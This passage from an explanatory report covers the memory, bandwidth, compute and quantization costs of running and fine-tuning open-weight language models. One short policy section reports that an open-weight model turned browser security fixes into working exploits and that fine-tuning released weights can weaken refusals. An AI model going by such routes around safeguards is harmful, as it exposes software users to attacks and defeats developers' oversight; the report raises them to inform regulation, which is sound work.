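# Hardware and cost of fine-tuning and running open-weight language models

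## What it means to run and adapt an open-weight model

An open-weight language model is an AI system that produces text and whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training; small models have a few billion and the largest a few trillion. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, stay on the company's servers, and customers send text to the model and get text back. Many open-weight developers publish through Hugging Face, a hosting site with more than three million models (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*).

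Developers who release a model's weights often keep back the training data, source code and training methods, so open weights are not the same as open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a check of sixteen notable releases, none of which included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Licences also differ. *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the licence for Ergo, which Amazon released in December 2026, lets users run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, even commercially, within an acceptable use policy. The missing data hardly matters to someone who only wants to run or adapt a finished model, because the parameters already hold what the training produced, and the main obstacle for that person is hardware.

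### Pre-training, fine-tuning and inference

Three kinds of work go into a language model, and they differ enormously in scale.

Pre-training builds a model by starting with random parameters and repeatedly adjusting them so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in a vast body of text. The text is split into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek pre-trained its largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens.

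Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data or tasks. Developers do much of it before release, usually calling it post-training, and anyone who has the weights can do more afterwards. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much fine-tuning can improve a model without a new round of pre-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with substantially more computation spent on that stage. Its score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Agent Arena, a leaderboard that compares models by how real users' sessions with them turn out, put K3 0.9% above the average model and K3.1 Pro 5.1% above it, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Post-training may not account for all of the improvement, since ITHome also reports that Moonshot AI replaced some of the model's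 attention layers, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones. This was also very large-scale fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning (training by reward) across hundreds of subject areas. A firm that teaches a small model the layout of its own invoices is doing the same kind of work at a tiny fraction of the scale.

Inference is running the model to get output. The parameters stay fixed, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. Amazon claims more than 400 tokens per second for Ergo on its own cloud service. A single answer costs little, but the volume is large and growing. Gillin cites figures from the cloud company Vercel showing that open-weight models rose from 7% of token traffic on its gateway in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026.

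### Total parameters, active parameters and FLOP

A dense model, the simplest design, uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model instead contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Moonshot AI's technical card, *Kimi K3*, lists 896 experts, of which 16 process any given token alongside two that all tokens share. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, but only 104 billion of them, under 4%, are active, meaning they are used to compute a given token.

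A machine has to store every parameter, because the next token may need any of the experts, but it only has to do arithmetic with the active ones. The usual unit for this arithmetic is the FLOP, a floating-point operation such as one multiplication or addition of two numbers. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about two FLOPs per active parameter per token, one to multiply and one to add. Applying this rule to five models, which serve as examples from here on, gives a sense of the range.

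| Model | Design | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 7B model | Dense | 7 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
| A 70B model | Dense | 70 billion | 70 billion | 140 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MoE | 671 billion | 37 billion | 74 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MoE | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 98 billion |
| Kimi K3 | MoE | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 208 billion |

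Meta's Llama 2 family of 2023 included dense models of both the smaller sizes in the table, and many developers have released others since. DeepSeek-V3 stores almost ten times as many parameters as the 70B model but needs about half the arithmetic for each token. Kimi K3 is forty times the size of the 70B model but needs only one and a half times the arithmetic. Total parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much computation these models need, though it does indicate how much storage they need.

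The rule of two FLOP per parameter leaves out part of the computation for attention, which grows as the text gets longer. The omitted part is small for short texts but can make up most of the computation for very long ones. For example, DeepSeek reports that at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, despite having more active parameters, because the company redesigned the attention.

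Training takes more computation per token than inference, about six FLOP per active parameter instead of two, because it must also calculate how to change each parameter. Multiplying six by V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training alone. For comparison, the research institute Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026. All three figures are estimates, and the one for V4-Pro is the crudest.

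### What the chips provide

Most of this work runs on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic. They are commonly compared with Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. Three of the H100's properties matter here.

Memory is one constraint on running an open-weight model, because the model's parameters have to fit on the GPUs that run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. ITHome puts the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights at about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter, so the weights alone would fill the memory of eighteen H100s. The outlet points out that being able to download such a model is very different from being able to run it at home, and no ordinary graphics card has nearly enough memory.

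Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its own memory, also matters because the chip has to fetch the active parameters before it can compute with them, and it sits idle while it waits. The H100's bandwidth is about 3.35 terabytes per second, enough to read its entire memory about 40 times a second.

Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP, the total amount of computation. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. V4-Pro's pre-training, at 10^25 FLOP, would take a single H100 about three hundred years. Ten thousand H100s could finish it in eleven days if they all ran at full speed, which in practice they never do. A thousand-token answer from a 7B model needs about as much arithmetic as an H100 can do in a hundredth of a second.

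Chips differ, so analysts often convert a collection of them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. This conversion ignores memory, so it can mislead for work that memory limits more than speed. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for China to fit within American export limits, has about 15% of the H100's speed, so a hundred H20s count as about fifteen H100-equivalents. But each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than an H100. Moonshot AI used H20s for part of its testing of Kimi K3.

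### How far open models trail closed ones

The cost of running open-weight models matters to more than hobbyists and thrifty companies because these models are only months behind closed ones. The strongest in early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were posted on Hugging Face in the first days of November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The strongest American one is Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active.

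In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag in days. He takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before, and Ergo had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. K3.1 Pro's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out, and by this method the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have had models of that quality in private for longer.

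Other methods give similar estimates of the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since the start of the year, or 8 points on its capabilities index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. DeepSeek judged that its own V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by three to six months.

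These figures probably make the open models look better than they are, because most of the tests are public and a developer can train towards a public test, on purpose or by accident. The essay *How far behind are open models* compares public with private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that estimate, Epoch AI's four-month gap would be closer to eight months. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it rested on private questions or held-out answers, the gap between the best closed and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. It has probably widened since, because the closed leader has risen from 58 to 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

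In the table Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2% on DeepSWE, a public coding test. But on Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 13.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%. Amazon ran the internal test itself and has a product to sell, but its own model scored only 20.5% on it, so the result does not look like marketing.

Private tests can also overstate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a model looks worse than it is if the host serves it badly. This probably explains some of the private-test gap, but nobody has shown how much. Four months is therefore a reasonable average lag, though the lag is longer on long or difficult work. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months for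 cyber capabilities.

### Why the hardware matters

Governments have mostly tried to find dangerous AI projects by their size. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. The total calculated above for V4-Pro is so close to this threshold that the model could fall on either side. Proposed international agreements would have states track chip clusters above a certain size. This approach makes sense for pre-training, which needs thousands of accelerators for weeks, uses a lot of electricity, costs a great deal and is hard to hide.

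Someone who downloads V4-Pro does not have to repeat the 10^25 FLOP of computation that DeepSeek used to train it. By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning the model on 33 million tokens, the equivalent of a few hundred books, would take a millionth of the computation of pre-training. Inference at modest volume can need even less. Neither activity has to come near the thresholds in rules written for the chips or FLOP that frontier laboratories use.

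Small models can also be harmful. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases that had not yet received them, for roughly $1,000 each. A late-2025 Future of Life Institute review of eight leading developers found no tamper-resistant safeguards on the weights that seven of them had released, so adapting a model can also weaken its refusals.

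Rules that count chips or FLOP may miss this work altogether, or only the smallest part of it. Which is true depends on quantities we can calculate: how much memory a model of a given size needs and on what machine, how much computation it takes to run or fine-tune the model, what that costs in dollars, and how much of the activity an inspector could see from outside.

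## How much memory a model needs, and what sets its speed

To run a model, a machine needs memory for the weights, for a cache that grows with the length of the text, and for some working space. The weights are usually the largest part and the easiest to work out:

weights in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a 7B model needs 14 GB and a 70B model needs 140 GB. The 7B model just fits on a 16 GB graphics card, while the 70B model needs two 80 GB H100s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers. At one byte each, V3's 671 billion parameters take 671 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s. They would take 1,342 GB at 16 bits. Using 4 bits halves the 8-bit figure but loses some precision.

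### The KV cache

The KV cache stores numbers the model computes for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. In every layer, the model turns each token into a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. To produce the next token, it compares a query from the latest token with all the earlier keys and uses the results to combine the corresponding values. Earlier keys and values do not change, so the software keeps them in the cache instead of recomputing them for each new token.

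Models run attention many times in parallel within each layer. Each parallel copy is a head, and in the original design every head has its own keys and values. The size of the cache is then:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The formula includes a 2 because the cache holds both keys and values. The head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) applies the formula to Llama-3-70B, a dense model from Meta with 80 layers and 64 heads of size 128. For a text of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the cache at 16 bits would take 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 × 128,000 bytes, or about 336 GB, more than twice the size of the weights. The real model needs about 42 GB because it uses grouped-query attention, in which each group of eight heads shares one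 set of keys and values. Weights and cache together then take 182 GB, so the model fits on two H100s with a short text but needs three with a text this long.

DeepSeek-V3 saves much more memory by compressing the keys and values of all the heads in a layer into a single list of 576 numbers, which takes 1,152 bytes per token at 16 bits. Its 61 layers together need 70 KB per token. Zhao and colleagues give 327 KB for the dense Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, although both already use grouped heads. The model learns this compression during training, so a user cannot just switch it on in a model trained without it.

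The table gives the combined size of the weights and cache for one text, excluding working space. The weights are stored at 16 bits for the dense models and 8 bits for DeepSeek-V3, and the cache is stored at 16 bits for every model.

| Model | Weights | Cache per token | Cache at 4,000 tokens | Cache at 128,000 tokens | Weights and long cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, separate keys and values for every head | 14 GB | 0.52 MB | 2 GB | 67 GB | 81 GB |
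| 70B, grouped heads | 140 GB | 0.33 MB | 1.3 GB | 42 GB | 182 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 GB | 0.07 MB | 0.3 GB | 9 GB | 680 GB |

The smallest model has the largest cache. Its row is based on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. *SqueezeAttention* (2024) gives a matching figure of about 0.5 MB per token for a model with 14 GB of weights. The 67 GB is hypothetical, because Meta built Llama 2 for texts of about 4,000 tokens, and newer small models share keys and values between heads, which makes the cache smaller. Still, the cache's size depends more on the design of the attention than on the number of parameters. These figures are for a single text, and a machine that handles several at once needs a cache for each.

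Developers can also shrink the cache by keeping only the most recent tokens, which weakens reasoning over long texts, or by storing it in fewer bits. Another option is to replace attention in most layers with something that uses less memory. Alibaba did this in Qwen3.6-27B, where only 16 of 64 layers use full attention and the other 48 keep a state whose size does not grow with the text. According to *Minima-KV* (2026), the model's attention cache takes about 8.6 GB for a text of about 131,000 tokens.

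### Working space

The rest of the memory holds intermediate results or is wasted because software allocates memory in blocks that it rarely fills exactly. No simple formula predicts this amount, so it has to be measured. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the peak memory use of four small models in a 4-bit format. The models ran on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M2 Pro chip and 16 GB of memory, and on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia board for robots and other devices, with 8 GB.

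On the laptop, peak memory was roughly 10% to 30% above the size of the model file, including the cache for fairly short texts. The largest model had the smallest percentage overhead. On the Jetson, peak memory was about twice the file size because the software kept separate copies of the weights for the processor and the graphics chip, even though both chips share the same physical memory. If the software does not store the weights twice, an extra 10% to 30% is a reasonable allowance for a short text, though it is probably more than large models need.

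### How DeepSeek-V4 compresses attention

At a million tokens, even V3's compact cache would take 70 GB, and the model would have to search all of it for each new token. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a design that stores and searches less. After the first two of its 61 layers, V4-Pro alternates between two kinds of attention.

Compressed Sparse Attention merges every four tokens into one cache entry, using weights learned in training, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. For each new token, a small index scores all the entries, and attention uses only the 1,024 with the highest scores.

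The other kind, Heavily Compressed Attention, merges every 128 tokens into one entry. That leaves about 7,800 entries for a million tokens, few enough for attention to use them all. In both kinds of layer, merging alone would prevent a token from attending to others in its own unfinished block, so each layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

With these settings, the cache takes about 5 KB per token across the whole model, or 5 GB for a million tokens. Each merged entry is a list of 512 numbers that serves as both key and value. The model stores 64 of the numbers in 16 bits each and the rest in 8 bits each, so an entry takes 576 bytes. Each entry covers four tokens, which comes to 144 bytes per token, and the index adds about 16. So a layer of the first kind needs about 160 bytes per token, compared with 1,152 for a layer of V3. A layer of the second kind needs less than 5 bytes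 per token.

DeepSeek's comparisons agree with this estimate. DeepSeek puts V4-Pro's cache at about 2% of what a common grouped-head design would need. That design would take about 250 GB for 61 layers. The company also puts the cache at 10% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, which implies about 50 GB for the older model. That is less than the 70 GB above, probably because DeepSeek assumed that most of V3.2's cache is stored as 8-bit numbers.

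At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 27% of V3.2's arithmetic, for a similar reason. V3.2 also uses an index to choose which earlier tokens matter, but its index scores all million tokens in every layer. V4-Pro's index scores a quarter as many entries, runs in about half the layers and uses 4-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek states the 27% in 8-bit-equivalent FLOP, so 4-bit arithmetic may account for part of the saving. But on a short prompt, V4-Pro needs about a third more arithmetic than V3.2, because it has 49 billion active parameters and V3.2 has 37 billion.

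DeepSeek's tests show no sign that compression on this scale makes a model worse at using long documents, though it plausibly could. Before post-training, V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, scored 44.7 on LongBench-V2, a test of long-document comprehension, compared with 40.2 for V3.2, which has more than twice as many parameters. DeepSeek ran the test itself, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of compression because the training data had changed as well as the attention.

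DeepSeek has since shrunk the cache further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and a cache of 890 bytes per token, not counting the small window of recent tokens. The cache is this small because layers share entries and most of it is stored in 4 bits. A million tokens therefore need less than 1 GB. When a model like this serves one user, the weights take up almost all of the memory.

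### Prefill and decode

Inference has two phases, and different parts of the hardware limit them. In prefill, the machine processes the prompt and fills the cache. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) likens prefill to training, because the chip works on all the tokens of the prompt together. It fetches each parameter from memory once and uses it for every token. During decode, each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch all the active parameters, use each once, and fetch them again for the next token.

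When a 7B model runs at 16 bits on one H100, reading its 14 GB of weights at 3.35 TB per second takes about 4.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is 14 billion FLOP, which takes the chip 0.014 milliseconds. In decode for a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and the user gets at most about 240 tokens per second. In prefill with a prompt of 3,000 tokens, reading the weights still takes 4.2 milliseconds but the arithmetic takes 42, so arithmetic limits the speed. The two times are equal for a prompt of about 300 tokens.

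Studies of real and modelled chips find the same pattern. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, needs roughly 100 times more data per FLOP in decode than in prefill. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) finds that memory already limits decode at 600 MHz, so a faster clock hardly helps. *SPAD* (2025), which models an H100, finds two exceptions. Prefill depends more on bandwidth when prompts are very short, such as 64 tokens, which fits the crossover at 300 calculated above. It also depends more on bandwidth when prompts are very long, because attention then puts more pressure on memory.

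When a chip serves many users together, each reading of the weights produces a token for every user, so decode speed depends less on memory bandwidth and more on arithmetic speed. But *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that each user has a separate cache, so bandwidth still limits the attention part of decode however many users there are.

Developers can also reduce the arithmetic in prefill. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash activates 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode, because most prompt tokens go through only the first half of its layers. This helps AI agents most, because they often take in far more text than they produce.

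### The speed limit for one user

Because decode for a single user waits on memory, a simple division gives an upper limit on its speed:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For each token, the chip reads mainly the model's active parameters from memory. A model with 42 billion active parameters stored at 4 bits each requires reading about 21 GB per token. The M5 Ultra, a desktop chip that Apple (2026) announced in August, has up to 512 GB of unified memory, shared by its processor and graphics cores, and a bandwidth of 1.2 TB per second. That bandwidth limits the model to about 57 tokens per second (1,200 GB / 21 GB). More arithmetic units would not raise this limit.

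The same division for the five example models, all at 4 bits on this chip, gives the following limits.

| Model | Weights | Read per token | Speed limit at 1.2 TB/s | Fits in 512 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.5 GB | 3.5 GB | 343 tokens/s | Yes |
| 70B | 35 GB | 35 GB | 34 tokens/s | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 336 GB | 18.5 GB | 65 tokens/s | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 800 GB | 24.5 GB | 49 tokens/s | No |
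| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 52 GB | 23 tokens/s | No |

These limits leave out the cache, which the chip must also read for each new token. For the 70B model with a text of 128,000 tokens, the cache adds 42 GB to the 35 GB of weights, and the limit falls from 34 tokens per second to about 16.

Real machines also run slower than the limit. Alfarizy and colleagues measured 127 tokens per second for Llama-3.2-1B on the M2 Pro laptop, which has a memory bandwidth of about 200 GB per second. The model's file is 0.81 GB, so the limit is about 247 tokens per second. The other dense models in the study also reached roughly half of their limits. Larger models may come closer, because fixed delays are a smaller share of the time when each token takes longer.

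DeepSeek-V3 can exceed the speed given by dividing memory bandwidth by the size of the weights read per token. It includes a small extra module that predicts further tokens with little computation, and the full model checks those predictions in parallel. When a prediction is right, one pass through the weights produces more than one token. The division therefore limits the number of passes per second, and the number of tokens per pass depends on how often the predictions are right.

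When a mixture-of-experts model is spread across many chips, the network between them also limits its speed. Zhao and colleagues estimate this limit for an idealised system in which each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. In each layer, every token goes to nine experts and its results come back, which moves about 6 MB. This takes 121 microseconds over a 50 GB per second network link. They double that to allow for overlapping two batches of work, then multiply by V3's 61 layers to get 14.8 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens per second. The same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second with the links inside Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 connected GPUs. They stress that nobody has tested the GB200 figure and that real systems run slower than 67 tokens per second on the 50 GB per second link.

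### Where the mixture-of-experts advantage fails

In the speed table, the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3 has a single-user speed limit nearly twice that of the much smaller 70B dense model. Mixture-of-experts models also need less arithmetic in training. Zhao and colleagues estimate about 250 billion FLOP per training token for V3, against 394 billion for a dense model of 72 billion parameters. Machines with plenty of moderately fast memory suit these models well. The same paper estimates that DeepSeek-V2, with 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active, can run at nearly 20 tokens per second on a personal computer, where dense models of similar ability typically stay below ten.

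Alfarizy and colleagues tested whether the advantage holds on much smaller hardware. They compared OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active, with three dense models of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 billion parameters. All four used the same software and 4-bit format. Each model ran 45 times on each device and generated up to 256 tokens per run.

| Model | Active / total parameters | File size | Speed on laptop | Speed on Jetson | Energy per token on Jetson |
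|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 / 1.0 billion | 0.81 GB | 127 tokens/s | 33 tokens/s | 0.45 J |
| OLMoE | 1.3 / 6.9 billion | 4.21 GB | 115 tokens/s | 23 tokens/s | 0.96 J |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 / 1.5 billion | 0.99 GB | 88 tokens/s | 25 tokens/s | 0.56 J |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 / 2.0 billion | 1.71 GB | 60 tokens/s | 15 tokens/s | 0.93 J |

On the laptop, OLMoE was about as fast as its active parameters would suggest, between the dense models with 1.0 and 1.5 billion parameters. On the Jetson, it was slower than both and used about twice as much energy per token as the smallest model. The researchers timed the individual steps to see whether choosing the experts caused the slowdown. On the Jetson, this step took less than 9% of the time spent in the expert layers. The measured share on the laptop was up to about a third, but the timing code inflated it by slowing the model there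 roughly fifteenfold.

They conclude that on hardware with limited memory bandwidth, a model's resource use depends on its total parameters rather than its active ones. This is clearly true of memory, but their speed measurements do not support it for speed. If the laptop had read OLMoE's whole 4.21 GB file for every token, its bandwidth would have capped the speed at about 47 tokens per second, but OLMoE ran at 115. Even on the Jetson, OLMoE was about 50% faster than Gemma, whose file is less than half as large.

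The poor result on the Jetson more likely came from a shortage of memory. OLMoE's peak use reached the board's full 8 GB, and it kept running only because the operating system moved some data into compressed swap space. The board drew 8.5 watts with OLMoE and more than 11 with the dense models, as one would expect if its chip spent more time waiting. The study did not separate this effect from the others, and the researchers caution that it covers one small mixture-of-experts model on two devices. It also did not measure answer quality, so it cannot show whether OLMoE's extra parameters were worth the memory.

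The same problem would be far worse for a large model. DeepSeek-V3's speed limit of 65 tokens per second holds only if all 336 GB of its weights are in fast memory. If the machine had to read the 18.5 GB of weights used for each token from a disk at 10 GB per second, each token would take almost two seconds.

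## Storing weights in fewer bits

Reading weights from disk is so slow that running a large model on modest hardware requires fitting the weights into fast memory. Quantization helps by storing each weight in fewer bits. It also speeds up decode, because a chip reads a quarter as many bytes per token from a 4-bit model as from a 16-bit one. However, it makes the weights less precise, since a 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values and a 4-bit number only 16.

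### Rounding a block of weights

Sixteen values cannot cover the whole range of a model's weights well, so most formats divide the weights into small blocks and store a scale for each block. MXFP4, the format of Kimi K3's experts, uses blocks of 32 weights. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) gives the rule:

scale = largest weight in the block, ignoring its sign ÷ 6

code = weight ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest allowed value

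restored weight = code × scale

The allowed values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. They are closer together near zero, where most weights are. The table applies the rule to eight weights instead of 32. The largest weight is 0.24, so the scale is 0.04.

| Weight | Weight ÷ scale | Code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.240 | 6.00 | 6 | 0.24 | 0 |
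| −0.190 | −4.75 | −4 | −0.16 | 0.030 |
| 0.130 | 3.25 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| −0.090 | −2.25 | −2 | −0.08 | 0.010 |
| 0.055 | 1.38 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| 0.045 | 1.13 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 0.025 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| −0.008 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |

The second weight changes the most because there is no code between 4 and 6, and the last one is rounded to zero. The root mean square of the errors is 10% of the root mean square of the weights. The real format allows only power-of-two scales, so software would use a nearby one such as 1/16 instead of 0.04.

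One unusually large weight can make the rest of its block less accurate. If the first weight were 2.4, the scale would be 0.4 and five of the other seven weights would become zero. Smaller blocks limit how many weights are affected but need more scales. MXFP4 uses 8 bits for the scale of each 32-weight block, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight.

Many other formats use evenly spaced whole numbers as codes and store an offset along with the scale, as Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe in *ProQuant*. The restored weight is scale × (code − offset), so a block whose weights are mostly positive does not waste half its codes on negative numbers.

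### Quantizing a finished model

Anyone with a model's weights can quantize it after training. Rounding errors matter only through their effect on a layer's output, which plain rounding ignores. GPTQ, a widely used method from 2023, runs a small sample of text through the model, records the inputs to each layer, and looks for rounded weights that change the layer's outputs as little as possible. It rounds the weights column by column, adjusting the remaining columns after each one to cancel part of the error. AWQ, from the same period, uses sample text to find the columns of weights that affect the output most and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision.

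These methods take little compute because they need little data and no retraining. Chen and colleagues used about 260,000 tokens (128 passages of 2,048 tokens) and two A800 GPUs for models of 30 and 35 billion parameters. Giving each expert its own number of bits takes longer. *Q-Strata* (2026) reports a one-time search of 23 to 89 GPU-hours per model.

Makers of these files usually leave some parts of the model at higher precision. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, used two public 4-bit files that differ in how much they leave at 16 bits. The DeepSeek-V3 file, made with AWQ, keeps one attention matrix at 16 bits and scales weights in groups of 128. The file for Kimi K2, an earlier one-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, quantizes only the experts and leaves attention, the shared experts and the output layer at 16 bits. Keeping those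 parts at 16 bits adds little memory because the experts hold nearly all the parameters, while every token passes through the 16-bit parts.

NF4 needs no sample text. The software only has to find the largest weight in each block of 64, so it can convert a model while loading it. NF4's sixteen levels are unevenly spaced so that, if the weights in a block follow a bell curve, each level represents about the same number of them. On a scale from −1 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.08 apart near zero and about 0.3 apart at the ends. NF4 is best known from QLoRA, a method of fine-tuning on top of a 4-bit model.

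### Mixed-bit files for home computers

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers. A GGUF file can store each group of weights at a different precision, and names such as Q2_K refer to the format of most of the weights. These formats use slightly more bits per weight than the number in their names because they also store scales and offsets. According to *QATFactory* (2026), Q4_K divides each block of 256 weights into eight smaller blocks, each with its own scale and offset, and quantizes the scales and offsets. Including these, Q4_K needs 4.5 bits per weight and Q2_K needs about 2.6.

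*Kimi K3 GGUF*, by the Hugging Face user GrEarl, describes a version of Kimi K3 that stores the experts in Q2_K and most of the rest in Q4_K. The output layer uses 8 bits because no later layer can average out its errors, and the router, which chooses the experts, uses 32. The conversion took 38.5 minutes on rented GPUs and cost about $8. GrEarl does not own enough hardware to run the converted model.

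GrEarl did not use an importance matrix, the usual way to improve files this small. The matrix records the average square of the input that each weight multiplies when the model runs on sample text. The error in a layer's output is the weight error times the input, so weights with large inputs need more careful rounding. 6block, in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 GGUF*, made an importance matrix from 476 KB of text in several languages. It also kept V4-Pro's attention and shared expert at 8 bits and the router at 32, because using the same low precision throughout would have damaged the index that the model uses to search long texts.

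Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized versions of popular models, chooses a format separately for each layer of each model. It argues that files calibrated on Wikipedia score too well on tests that also use Wikipedia, so it calibrates on chat and coding-agent text instead.

### Training with the rounding in place

A developer can also adapt the model to rounding during training, which is called quantization-aware training. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how DeepSeek did this in V4-Pro's post-training. The training software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights. At each step it rounds the expert weights to MXFP4, computes the model's output with the rounded weights, and works out how the weights should change. It then applies that change to the master copy as if no rounding had happened. Over many steps, the master copy moves towards weights that still work well once rounded.

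DeepSeek's existing software computed in 8 bits, and the company found it could convert the 4-bit weights to 8 bits without further loss, so it did not have to rewrite the software. DeepSeek used the 4-bit weights directly to generate practice answers for reinforcement learning. This reduced the memory needed for generation and let the model learn from the same behaviour that users would get.

The extra computation is small for a developer that is already training the model. Anyone else has to do a training run, which needs far more hardware than GPTQ. It is harder to also round the activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between layers, to 4 bits. *ReQAT* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to a few extremely large activations, which ruin a block as the 2.4 did in the example above. This may be why Moonshot AI gave Kimi K3 4-bit weights but 8-bit activations.

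Unsloth's tests of Google's Gemma 3 suggest that this kind of training works well. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 67.07% at 4 bits and 67.15% at 16. The 27-billion-parameter model lost more, scoring 70.64% at 4 bits and 71.5% at 16.

### How much quality each bit costs

Recent studies seldom test 8-bit weights on their own, probably because the loss in quality is so small. V3 was trained largely in 8 bits, which also suggests that the loss is small, and 6block uses 8 bits to protect certain parts of the model.

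At 4 bits the loss is usually small too. In a July 2025 Hugging Face post, Fernanda24 tested a mixed-bit file of Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba, on 225 programming exercises. The file solved 60.9% of them, two exercises fewer than the 16-bit version, which solved 61.8%. This is one person's run, and a test this short could miss a real loss of several points.

Below 4 bits, quality falls faster with each bit removed. The table shows results from studies that used the same number of bits per weight for all experts. Chen and colleagues kept the rest of the model at higher precision in their tests. All four models in the table are mixtures of experts, and all but the first are much smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

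| Bits per expert weight | Model | Test | 16-bit score | Quantized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 (mixed) | Qwen3-Coder 480B | Programming exercises | 61.8 | 60.9 |
| 3 | Mixtral 8x7B | Eight multiple-choice tests | 72.7 | 70.9 |
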